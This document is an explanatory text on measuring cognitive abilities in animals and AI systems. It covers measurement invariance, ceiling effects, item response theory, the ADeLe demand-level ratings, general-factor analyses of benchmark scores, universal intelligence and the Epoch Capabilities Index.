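To test for invariance, psychologists fit a statistical model to both groups' answers. They check whether the same questions go together in both groups, whether each question is equally sensitive to the ability, and whether members of the two groups with equal ability do equally well on each question. All three must hold before psychologists can compare the groups' averages. A simpler method checks each question separately. Suppose 80% of one group but only 50% of the other answer a question correctly, among people who got 15 of the other 19 right. That question probably requires something extra from the second group.

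Neither method can detect a handicap that affects every question equally. In the memory example, distraction is as likely on one trial as on another, so the scores would look normal. The researcher would have to find the distraction and remove it, as Zentall's group did with the container. These statistical methods also need many individuals, which animal studies seldom have.

Human questionnaires given to language models have failed much cruder checks. In *Do personality tests generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023), Florian Dorner, Tom Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. On a five-point scale, a model that strongly agrees with both statements gets 5 for one and 1 for the other, which is reverse-scored. Its average is 3, the same as that of a person who chose the middle option twice. When the researchers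 prompted models to play different personalities, the answers also didn't separate into the five traits psychologists find in people.

Greg Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They found that, under particular prompts, some models gave consistent answers that agreed with other measures of the same traits, especially larger models trained to follow instructions. So invariance may hold for one model and prompt and fail for another. Researchers can't assume it holds just because a questionnaire works well with people, so they have to test it again for each new kind of system.

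### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave the transparent cylinder test to three members of the crow family. Ravens were right on every trial, jackdaws on 97% and New Caledonian crows on 92%. Ravens did as well as great apes, which have far larger brains, and this counts against a simple link between brain size and success. But it doesn't show that ravens and apes have equal self-control, because neither had room to score higher, a problem called a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* is the reverse, when a test is so hard that weak and moderately good systems all fail. In a test with two cups, the floor is 50%, because guessing alone gets half the trials right on average.

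Ceilings also distort comparisons of progress. If training raises one system from 50% to 70% and another from 90% to 98%, the first hasn't necessarily improved more, since the second could have gained at most 10 points. A tester can avoid both effects by trying out tasks of varying difficulty beforehand and keeping a range on which each system gets some right and some wrong.

### Too few animals

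Even a fair test can mislead if only a few animals take it. ManyPrimates, a collaboration of primate researchers, reviewed 574 studies of primate cognition from 2014 to 2019 and found a median sample of seven animals. If five of seven chimpanzees pass a test, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such chimpanzees that would pass runs from about 29% to 96%. If all seven fail, the ability may still be fairly common, because seven animals would all fail about 6% of the time even if a third of the species could pass. Running more trials with each animal gives a better estimate for those seven but adds little information about the rest of the species.

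ManyPrimates responded by getting many zoos, sanctuaries and laboratories to run the same experiment. *The evolution of primate short-term memory* (2022) reports results for 421 primates from 41 species that had to remember where food was after a delay. Longer delays generally lowered scores, and closely related species tended to have similar scores.

Pooling works well for broad patterns, but 421 animals in 41 species is only about ten per species. Pooling also can't fix an unfair task. If the cups or the human experimenter put one species at a disadvantage, testing more animals will make the estimate more precise but leave it biased.

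### Right once or right every time

Mitchell points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities* that studies of AI usually report accuracy on a benchmark without checking whether a system gives the same answer when asked again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how poorly it can do.

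Two models can both score 97% on a single try and differ greatly in consistency. If one always fails the same 3% of questions, it will be right five times out of five on the other 97%. If the other has an independent 97% chance of being right on every attempt, it will be right all five times on only about 86% of questions (0.97⁵). Repeating each question and taking the most common answer would correct most of the second model's mistakes, but the first would have to improve on the particular questions it fails. Testers therefore have to report the number of attempts with any consistency score, since even a very reliable system will eventually make a mistake if asked often enough.

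Which figure matters depends on the purpose. If guessing is unlikely to succeed, one correct solution is good evidence that a system can solve a problem, and that may be enough for someone who can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Someone who relies on a model to read warning signs needs to know how often it is right on every attempt.

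## Turning test results into ability levels

Even a fair test gives only a percentage, which depends on the tasks as much as on the system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this figure doesn't give the model's chance of solving any particular problem, even one that is obviously easy or very hard. It is also a poor guide to how the model will do on other maths tests.

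### From an average to a level

Suppose we rate logic puzzles by demand level, from 2 (fairly easy) to 5 (very hard), and give them to an invented system.

| Demand level | Solved | Odds of success | Log of the odds | Puzzles in even mix | Puzzles in harder mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 84% | 5.25 | 1.66 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 62% | 1.63 | 0.49 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.49 | −0.71 | 25 | 55 |

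A plot of the second column against the first is the system's *characteristic curve*. To fit a curve by hand, we divide successes by failures to get the odds and take the natural logarithm. The logarithm falls by about 1.2 at each level, so the points lie almost on a straight line. A 50% chance means odds of 1 and a logarithm of 0, which the line reaches about 0.4 of a level above 4. The system's ability level is therefore 4.4, and its curve is

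P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2(4.4 − demand level)))

This formula gives back all four percentages to within half a point.

The system's level is 4.4 on both mixes, but it solves 68.5% of the puzzles on the even mix and 49.9% on the harder one. Someone who saw only the two averages would think it had got much worse. A weaker system can even have a higher average than a stronger one if they are tested on different mixes. A system with a level of 5.0 and an equally steep curve would solve about 65% of the harder mix, less than the 68.5% that the weaker system solves on the even mix.

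### Item response theory

Here we knew how hard each puzzle was before the test. Psychologists usually don't, so they estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people together, from a table of who answered what correctly. The usual method is *item response theory*, and its most common formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. A simpler version, the Rasch model, uses the same *a* for every question, and a more complicated one allows for lucky guesses. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

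The difficulties are estimated from the answers, so they depend on who took the test. The answers don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so analysts often set the group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A model that scored +1 among the systems of 2024 might score −2 among those of 2026 without having changed. If both groups answered some of the same questions, analysts can use those questions to align the two scales.

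A change in the order of difficulty is harder to correct. A long multiplication may be harder than a short word problem for language models without a calculator, but it is easier for models with one. Shifting or stretching the scale cannot turn one order into the other, so the multiplication has no single difficulty that holds for both groups. The ADeLe Team's objection to scales that depend on the models tested also applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to put many models on one scale. The problem is smaller with people, whose abilities as a group change slowly.

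Item response theory also can't predict success on a question nobody has tried, because that question has no estimated difficulty yet. But it is useful for shortening tests. Researchers have used it to pick a small set of questions from a benchmark and estimate a new model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to them.

### How ADeLe works

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", avoids the dependence on other systems by rating each question in advance. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the method in *Nature* in April.

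They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above" and sample questions for every level. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing what one doesn't know, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two are *atypicality*, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the internet, and *volume*, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. They also calculated a nineteenth figure, *unguessability*, from the number of answer options.

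Each level corresponds to the size of a group of people. A question is at level 3, for example, if a group of 10³, or 1,000, people would have a 95% chance of including at least one who could answer it. This means about three people in a thousand could answer it, and with each further level such people become about ten times rarer. An ability of 4 is therefore not "twice" an ability of 2 in any ordinary sense, although Zhou and colleagues call this a ratio scale. The rule also fits some of their examples badly. The 2025 preprint suggests level 4 for the Sally-Anne task, in which a child must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, not where Anne moved it. Most five-year-olds can do this, so the rule would put the task near the bottom of the scale.

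OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on all 18 demands. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. About a third were from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. Fifteen language models then answered the questions.

Hardly any questions demand only logical reasoning, so to draw a model's curve for it, Zhou and colleagues use, at each level, the questions on which no other demand is higher. A question with logic at 3, comprehension at 2 and maths knowledge at 3 counts towards the level-3 point for logic, but it would not if it required maths knowledge at level 5. They fit a curve to the points, read off the ability level and repeat this for the other 17 demands. The 18 levels make up the model's ability profile.

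The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Within the Meta and DeepSeek families, larger models had higher levels on nearly every ability, but the last increase in size raised those levels much less than earlier ones did. Knowledge depended mostly on size, while models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering did better at logic, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding people.

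All 15 models date from early 2025 or before. The best, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right, so the questions would be too easy to measure the models of late 2026 well. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since, and has asked other researchers to help build new versions. Prunty and colleagues have adapted the method to workplace tasks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own ability scales in 2025, but experts assign those levels by judgement, not from a curve.

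### Can an AI system rate the questions?

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with consensus ratings that human experts reached after discussing their disagreements. They used an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o averaged 0.86, while DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83 and a much smaller model from Meta reached 0.74. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, the agreement between GPT-4o's new and old ratings was 0.92.

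These are good figures, though the index can overstate how well raters agree. If 45 of 50 questions obviously require no understanding of other people, two raters who both give those a 0 will agree well overall even if they differ completely on the other five.

Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were large. It rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied science, while the experts rated it 0, presumably because they counted it as natural science. In the 900 cases that the experts rated, GPT-4o gave the higher rating whenever the two differed by at least two levels on a question's main demand. A rater that consistently overrates demands makes every model look more able, since the models seem to succeed at harder tasks. Adding one level to every rating would raise all the profiles by one and leave comparisons between models unchanged, but overrating only some subjects would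 make the models appear to have strengths they don't have.

GPT-4o rates questions that it then has to answer, so it might rate a question as easy because it is confident in a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found almost no overall relation between its rating errors and its failures (an average correlation of −0.06), though the correlations for individual demands ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead barely changed how well the ratings predicted success.

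### Benchmarks that measure something else

The ratings can show what a benchmark requires before any model takes it. For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team listed the abilities the benchmark claimed to measure and those it did measure, then calculated the percentage of all the listed abilities that were on both lists. The highest figure was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems, and nine of the 14 benchmarks had 0%.

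The result of zero is less bad than it sounds. To count as measuring an ability, a benchmark needs questions at a range of levels, and it shouldn't depend on abilities it doesn't mention. The LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, is one of the nine that fell short, even though its logic questions do require logic. An exam for choosing law students can reasonably concentrate on the narrow range of levels where applicants differ, but that range is a serious problem when someone uses the exam to compare a weak language model with a strong one.

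Zhou and colleagues rated how much reasoning and knowledge are required by several benchmarks that researchers had cited in debates about whether AI can "reason". GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, requires only low levels of reasoning, so the near-perfect scores of 2025 were not evidence of advanced reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a harder selection from a set of expert science questions. It requires more knowledge than the full set but, if anything, slightly less reasoning.

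OlymMATH, which has easy and hard sets of olympiad-style problems, is a better test of reasoning. One DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy set and 13.3% on the hard one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to most reasoning demands rising from around level 3 to level 4, close to the model's own level, where its curve is steepest. A system far above or below that range would have lost much less. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because a 48-point drop over one level would require a curve about twice as steep as our invented system's. Atypicality and volume were also slightly higher in the hard set, and may account for some of the drop.

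The best-known dispute was over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and increased the size of the puzzles until the models failed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the number of moves required. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve 77% of eight-disc puzzles (255 moves), 36% with ten discs and under 2% with twelve, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. The failure still matters to anyone who needs a long plan carried out without mistakes, but "low reliability over thousands of steps" describes it better than "can't reason".

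*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports similar problems. Twenty-nine reviewers read the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and often found that the tasks and scoring didn't support the claims. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Both checks are worth doing, because reading a paper can reveal a vague definition or a missing statistical test, while rating the questions can reveal that a clearly defined ability hardly matters for answering them.

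### Predicting success on new tasks

A level of 4.4 for logic is just a label unless it helps predict how the system will do on tasks that weren't used to estimate it. To test their ratings this way, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model. The program learned from the model's past results which combinations of demands led to success, then predicted whether the model would succeed on other questions.

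They scored the predictions by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The averages over the 15 models, weighted by their accuracy, were as follows.

| What the program knew about each question | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
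| 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

A score of 0.81 is better than it may look, because individual results depend a lot on chance even when we know a system's curve perfectly. If we knew our invented system's exact chance of success at each level, we would still score only 0.80 on the even mix of puzzles.

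The last column covers new benchmarks, the most demanding test, and its results are the least impressive. The full set of ratings beats a single rating of difficulty by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where six ratings do almost as well as nineteen. These figures are averages, and results differ between models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the program scored 0.80 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks but 0.67 for o1, the strongest model. The ratings clearly carry over to new material, but much of what they add to a single difficulty rating is specific to the kinds of test the program has already seen.

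The third row shows that much of a model's success can be predicted just from how easy a question is to guess, how long it takes and how familiar it looks. This is something of a problem for the benchmarks, because they aren't supposed to measure any of these things.

### Strength in one ability, weakness in another

The prediction program uses the ratings of the questions, not the model's 18 ability levels, so its success is more direct evidence for the ratings than for the ability levels. Predicting from the ability levels requires a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

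Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is well above the average demand, but they predict it will fail because its second ability is too low. If we put the difference between each level and its demand into the standard logistic curve, with a steepness of 1, the system's chances of meeting the four demands are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The prediction for the whole task varies widely with the rule used to combine these chances.

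| Rule | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Average of the four | 67% |
| Geometric mean | 52% |
| Lowest of the four | 12% |
| All four multiplied together | 7% |

The right rule for combining abilities depends on the task. Someone who can't see a friend's face in the dark may recognise the voice, so one ability can compensate for the other. But being good at logic won't help a person read a question in a language they don't know. If the rule allows too much compensation, predictions for tasks like the second will be too high. If it allows none, predictions will be too low for systems that can use a different ability.

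Zhou and colleagues tried several rules on the real profiles. The average scored 0.741 on the measure described above, the geometric mean 0.738, and a rule between the two 0.757. These scores are too close to show how abilities combine, and all three are well below the 0.838 that the trained program reached on familiar tasks. One reason may be that a single rule can't suit every kind of question.

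### Demands that rise together

Overlap between demands led Prunty and colleagues to merge some of their abilities, and the same kind of overlap affects ADeLe's profiles. Suppose a set of maths problems demands level 4 of both logic and maths knowledge, and a system can handle the logic in 90% of them but has the knowledge for only 30%. If it needs both and the two are independent, it will solve 27%. Because neither demand is higher than the other, that 27% becomes the level-4 point on both curves, and the system looks poor at logic even though it mainly lacks knowledge.

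So an ADeLe profile depends on the questions in the test, though not on which other models took it. If we swapped these problems for logic puzzles about everyday life, the system's logic level would rise. Our invented system stayed at 4.4 when we changed the mix of puzzles only because they differed in nothing but how much logic they demanded. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may be less accurate when questions mix several demands, and say it is hard to write questions that demand a lot of reasoning and little else.

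Selecting questions by their highest demand also leaves few questions at some points on the curves. One point on the curve for understanding other people is based on 13 questions, so chance alone could put it off by 14 percentage points. One point on the curve for verbal expression is based on a single question. The fitting procedure gives such points less weight, but the curves remain uncertain there.

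### What a 50% level leaves out

An ability of 4.4 means that the system fails half the time at level 4.4. Our invented system is 90% reliable only up to about level 2.6. Another system could have the same ability but a much steeper curve, with a steepness of 3 instead of 1.2, and be 90% reliable up to level 3.7. The second system is much safer for routine work at level 3, where it fails on 1 or 2 tasks in 100 while the first fails on 16. Reporting the 90% level next to the 50% level would show this difference.

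In the published profiles, the ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. This equals the 50% point if the system almost always succeeds at level 0, and it can't be negative, which is convenient for very weak models. But when the curve is flat, the area is larger than the 50% point. With a 50% point of 4.4 and a steepness of 0.3, for example, the area is about 5.2, so an unreliable system can get a higher "ability" than a reliable one with the same 50% point.

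Strong models are also difficult to place, because their curves may not fall to 50% within the levels tested. Suppose a model solves 90%, 85% and 80% of questions at levels 3, 4 and 5. A straight line through the log odds reaches 50% at about level 8.4. If the model had solved 75% at level 5 instead, the estimate would be about 7.1. Zhou and colleagues stabilize such estimates by adding an imaginary result of 0% at level 20 and giving it half of the total weight. The assumption that every system eventually fails is reasonable, but any estimate above level 5 then depends heavily on where they put that point, so using harder questions would be a better remedy.

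### Measurement layouts

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), John Burden and colleagues write down in advance how a task's features and a system's abilities should combine to produce success. They call this a *measurement layout*. A layout can include the assumption, for instance, that good eyesight doesn't make up for poor navigation. They start with a range of possible levels for each ability and use the test results to work out which levels are more probable.

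They applied this method to 68 programs that had competed in the Animal-AI Olympics, where programs search a simulated arena for food in tasks modelled on animal experiments. They also tested 30 artificial agents on object-permanence tasks.

Suppose an agent has either poor sight or poor navigation, but not both, and we think the two equally likely. It fails to reach a small, distant piece of food behind a wall. If either weakness would cause failure 80% of the time, the two remain equally likely. We then remove the wall, and the agent reaches the food. An agent with poor sight would do that 20% of the time and one with poor navigation 90% of the time, so the odds are now 90 to 20 that navigation is the weakness, a probability of 82%. A second success without the wall raises this to 95%.

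If the two demands were equal, ADeLe would count the failure behind the wall in the curves for both abilities, whereas a layout can use the other trials to identify which ability caused the failure. A layout can also work with few trials and reports how uncertain each level is, which makes it better suited to animals, since they can't answer 16,000 questions.

Zhou and colleagues object that this method is hard to use on a large scale because experts have to design the layout and rate the tasks. A wrong layout can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. If the agent in our example had good sight and navigation but was afraid of walls, the calculation would still attribute its failures to poor navigation, because the layout didn't include fear as a possible cause. Predicting the results of new trials would help to catch the mistake. An agent that navigates badly should also get lost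 in a maze of low hedges or ditches, while an agent that is only afraid of walls should do well there.

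## Reporting one number or a profile

Suppose a test measures two systems' levels of planning and language. System A has levels of 6 and 1, and system B has 3 and 3. To decide which system is more intelligent overall, we have to combine each system's two levels, and the answer depends on how we do it.

| Rule | A (6, 1) | B (3, 3) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 3 | A |
| 0.3 for planning, 0.7 for language | 2.5 | 3 | B |
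| Geometric mean | 2.4 | 3 | B |

With a weighted average, A wins whenever planning has a weight above 0.4. The test results give no reason to choose a weight above or below 0.4. A delivery company might have a reason, and a translation agency would have a different one.

Whether A or B scores higher also depends on the type of scale. If the levels are only ranks, we can relabel level 6 as level 4 without changing their order, and A's equally weighted average falls to 2.5, below B's. If the scale has equal steps but no true zero, we can add 10 to every level, and A then has the higher geometric mean, 13.3 to B's 13.

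### Comparing systems without weights

Some systems can be compared without choosing weights. A third system, C, with levels of 6 and 3, is as good as B at language and better at planning. It therefore scores higher than B under any positive weights, and relabelling the ranks can't reverse that. One system *dominates* another when it is at least as high on every kind of ability and higher on at least one. C dominates B, so it is fair to call C more intelligent, as far as the listed abilities go.

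In many pairs of systems, neither dominates the other. This is true of A and B, and of chimpanzees and young children, since the chimpanzees were better at using a stick and the children were better at copying a solution. Longer lists of abilities make dominance rarer. If two systems' levels were unrelated, the chance that one dominated the other would be 1 in 2 with two abilities and 1 in 131,072 with ADeLe's 18. Measurement error also makes dominance harder to detect. If C is really ahead on all 18 abilities and a test gets each comparison right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the test will show C ahead on all 18 only about 40% of the time.

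In practice the levels are correlated. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and the same is true of AI models, so dominance is much more common than one in 131,072. This correlation is also the main argument for reporting a single number.

### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was responsible, and developed factor analysis to estimate it. In his model,

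score on a test = loading × *g* + a part specific to that test

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on *g*. If we put the scores and *g* on scales with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

We can therefore work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, tests 1 and 3 at 0.63, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.56. Then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of test 1's loading, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for test 2 and 0.7 for test 3. Each squared loading is the share of that test's variance that *g* accounts for, and the three shares average about 65%.

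A fourth test can show that one factor isn't enough. If it correlates with test 1 at 0.54, its loading should be 0.6, and it should correlate with test 3 at 0.42. If the real figure is 0.70, tests 3 and 4 have something in common besides *g*, and the analyst adds a second factor. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, give the general version for unrelated factors:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

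R is the table of correlations between tests, Λ holds the loading of every test on every factor, and Ψ holds the variance specific to each test. A computer searches for the loadings that most closely reproduce R. With more than one factor, many sets of loadings fit equally well, so the analyst has some freedom in defining and naming the factors.

Principal component analysis is a similar method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. It includes the variance specific to each test, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from factor analysis.

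The evidence for a general factor, *g*, in people is strong. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of mental tests. Different sets of tests produce versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95, and *g* strongly predicts educational attainment and job performance.

For other animals, Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, cites first factors that explain about 35% of the variance in mice, 44% in bowerbirds and 47% across 62 species of primates, but possibly no such factor in fish. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because even with five completely unrelated tests, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.18, it accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.18) / 5, or 34%. That correlation is weak, and it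 is the average Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found in a 2020 meta-analysis of non-human animals.

The primate figure also comes from comparing species, using published reports of behaviour such as tool use and innovation. Species can differ in overall ability even if individuals within each species who do well on one task don't tend to do well on others. In 2012, Esther Herrmann and Josep Call looked for individual chimpanzees that did consistently well across tasks, and found clusters of abilities but no general factor.

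### Does a general factor have a single cause?

Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as something in the mind that causes test scores to correlate. Some psychologists have proposed possible causes, such as mental processing speed or a particular brain network. But the regularity can also arise without a cause of this kind.

Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores can correlate even if no single process is common to all the tests. Suppose a brain has 100 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for about (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the variance. That is well within the range found in humans, although there is probably no process that all ten tests use. Scores may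 also correlate because abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

A general factor lets us predict one score from another within the group tested, but it doesn't establish why the scores are correlated. It also reflects only differences within that group. If everyone in the group has an ability to the same degree, that ability can't explain why some score higher than others, and factor analysis will miss it, however important it is.

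### How many factors do language models have?

Three analyses of language models reached different answers: *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), a 2023 study by Ilić, and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 varied tasks | Three factors, which together explain 82% of the variance |
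| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 subtests, 19 of them from MMLU | One factor, 85% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One component with about half the variance, and a borderline second |

Burnell and colleagues interpreted their factors as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, a trade-off that a single score would not show. But because there were so few models, the fit statistics for the three factors were poor. Models scored high on Epoch AI's second component if they were good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

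The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the population of models and to narrow sets of tests. Human abilities have a stable structure, but AI developers replace their models every few months. If nearly all models of one generation can follow instructions, or nearly none can, that ability won't appear as a factor, though it may appear among models from a year earlier or later.

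Mixing generations of models can also create a general factor. Suppose maths and writing scores are unrelated among models from the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test. The older models average 30 on both tests and the newer ones 70. If we pool equal numbers of each, the correlation between maths and writing is 400 / (400 + 25), or 0.94. The models in Ilić's study ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that spread may have had a similar effect.

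A factor can only reflect what the tests cover. Most of Ilić's tests were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and Ilić had dropped those that were too hard for most of the models. The ADeLe Team says Epoch AI's analysis relied mostly on reasoning and maths.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding when to stop adding them. One standard rule gave two factors for Ilić's main data, but Ilić rejected the second because it made little sense. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, partly because they wanted to explain 85% of the variance.

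Newer studies have tried to remove the effects of size and time. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor on one large leaderboard was largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in July 2026. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance and closely followed release date. In a separate factor analysis that kept three factors, adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but this drop is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no drop. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

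Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. Its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from late 2024 onward. But the last group had only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using data on more than 4,000 models. The best-supported structure had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted answers held back from the analysis with an average error of 0.21, a small improvement over 0.23 for a general factor alone. All six structures left some patterns unexplained.

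Together, the studies give good evidence that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even after allowing for the models' age. They give much weaker evidence about how many further factors there are, and they don't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, all the tasks depend on a single ability, so improving it helps everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

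Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on coding agents evidently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Training a model heavily in one area and measuring how much it improves in distant ones would be a better test. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general component, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

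### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, describe a single measure that doesn't depend on a list of abilities or on a population. It averages an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−C(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, which chooses each action, possibly at random, on the basis of everything it has observed so far.
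- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments, with a limit on the total reward available in each.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- C(μ) is the environment's complexity, or the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. (Legg and Hutter write K, which already stands for search efficiency.)
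- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−C(μ)) gives an environment with a 10-bit program a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent agent should expect simple environments, so they should count for more.

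The measure is precise, doesn't stop at human level and applies in principle to anything that acts and receives rewards. But nobody can calculate it exactly because, like Chollet's formula, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Legg and Hutter suggest using a computable measure of complexity instead and testing an agent on a large sample of simulated environments.

A more fundamental objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, or technically on the *reference machine* that runs it. Suppose agent A earns a reward of 1 in a maze and 0 in a card game, while agent B does the reverse, and we ignore all other environments.

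| Language | Bits for the maze | Bits for the card game | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.004 |
| Second | 8 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.125 |

The ranking reverses although neither agent has changed. A well-known theorem limits the difference in length between the shortest equivalent programs in two languages to a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But each bit of difference changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 5-bit difference can change it 32-fold, and a 100-bit difference can change it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

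An agent's universal intelligence score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. They also proved that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence on one machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

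Requiring a simple, natural machine instead of a contrived one would exclude the worst cases, but we would need a standard of simplicity that doesn't depend on a language, and reasonable languages can still give different weights. The formula therefore leaves the weights open, since they depend on which language we choose. If one agent dominates another, earning at least as much in every environment, it will never score lower, whatever the language.

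### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more practical attempt at a single score. Epoch AI built it from 41 benchmarks so that people can compare models released years apart, even though few benchmarks stay useful for that long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the underlying statistical model. It is much like item response theory, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of questions and an AI model's expected score instead of its chance of success. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If these models all score lower on benchmark Y than on X, then Y is harder, and the index accounts for that when scoring a model tested only on Y.

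Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are as arbitrary as those on a thermometer, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI therefore publishes curves that convert an index value into the expected score on each benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 170, and both curves have a steepness *a* of 0.1. Moving from 130 to 150 on the index would raise the expected score from 27% to 73% on the first benchmark, but only from 2% to 12% on the second.

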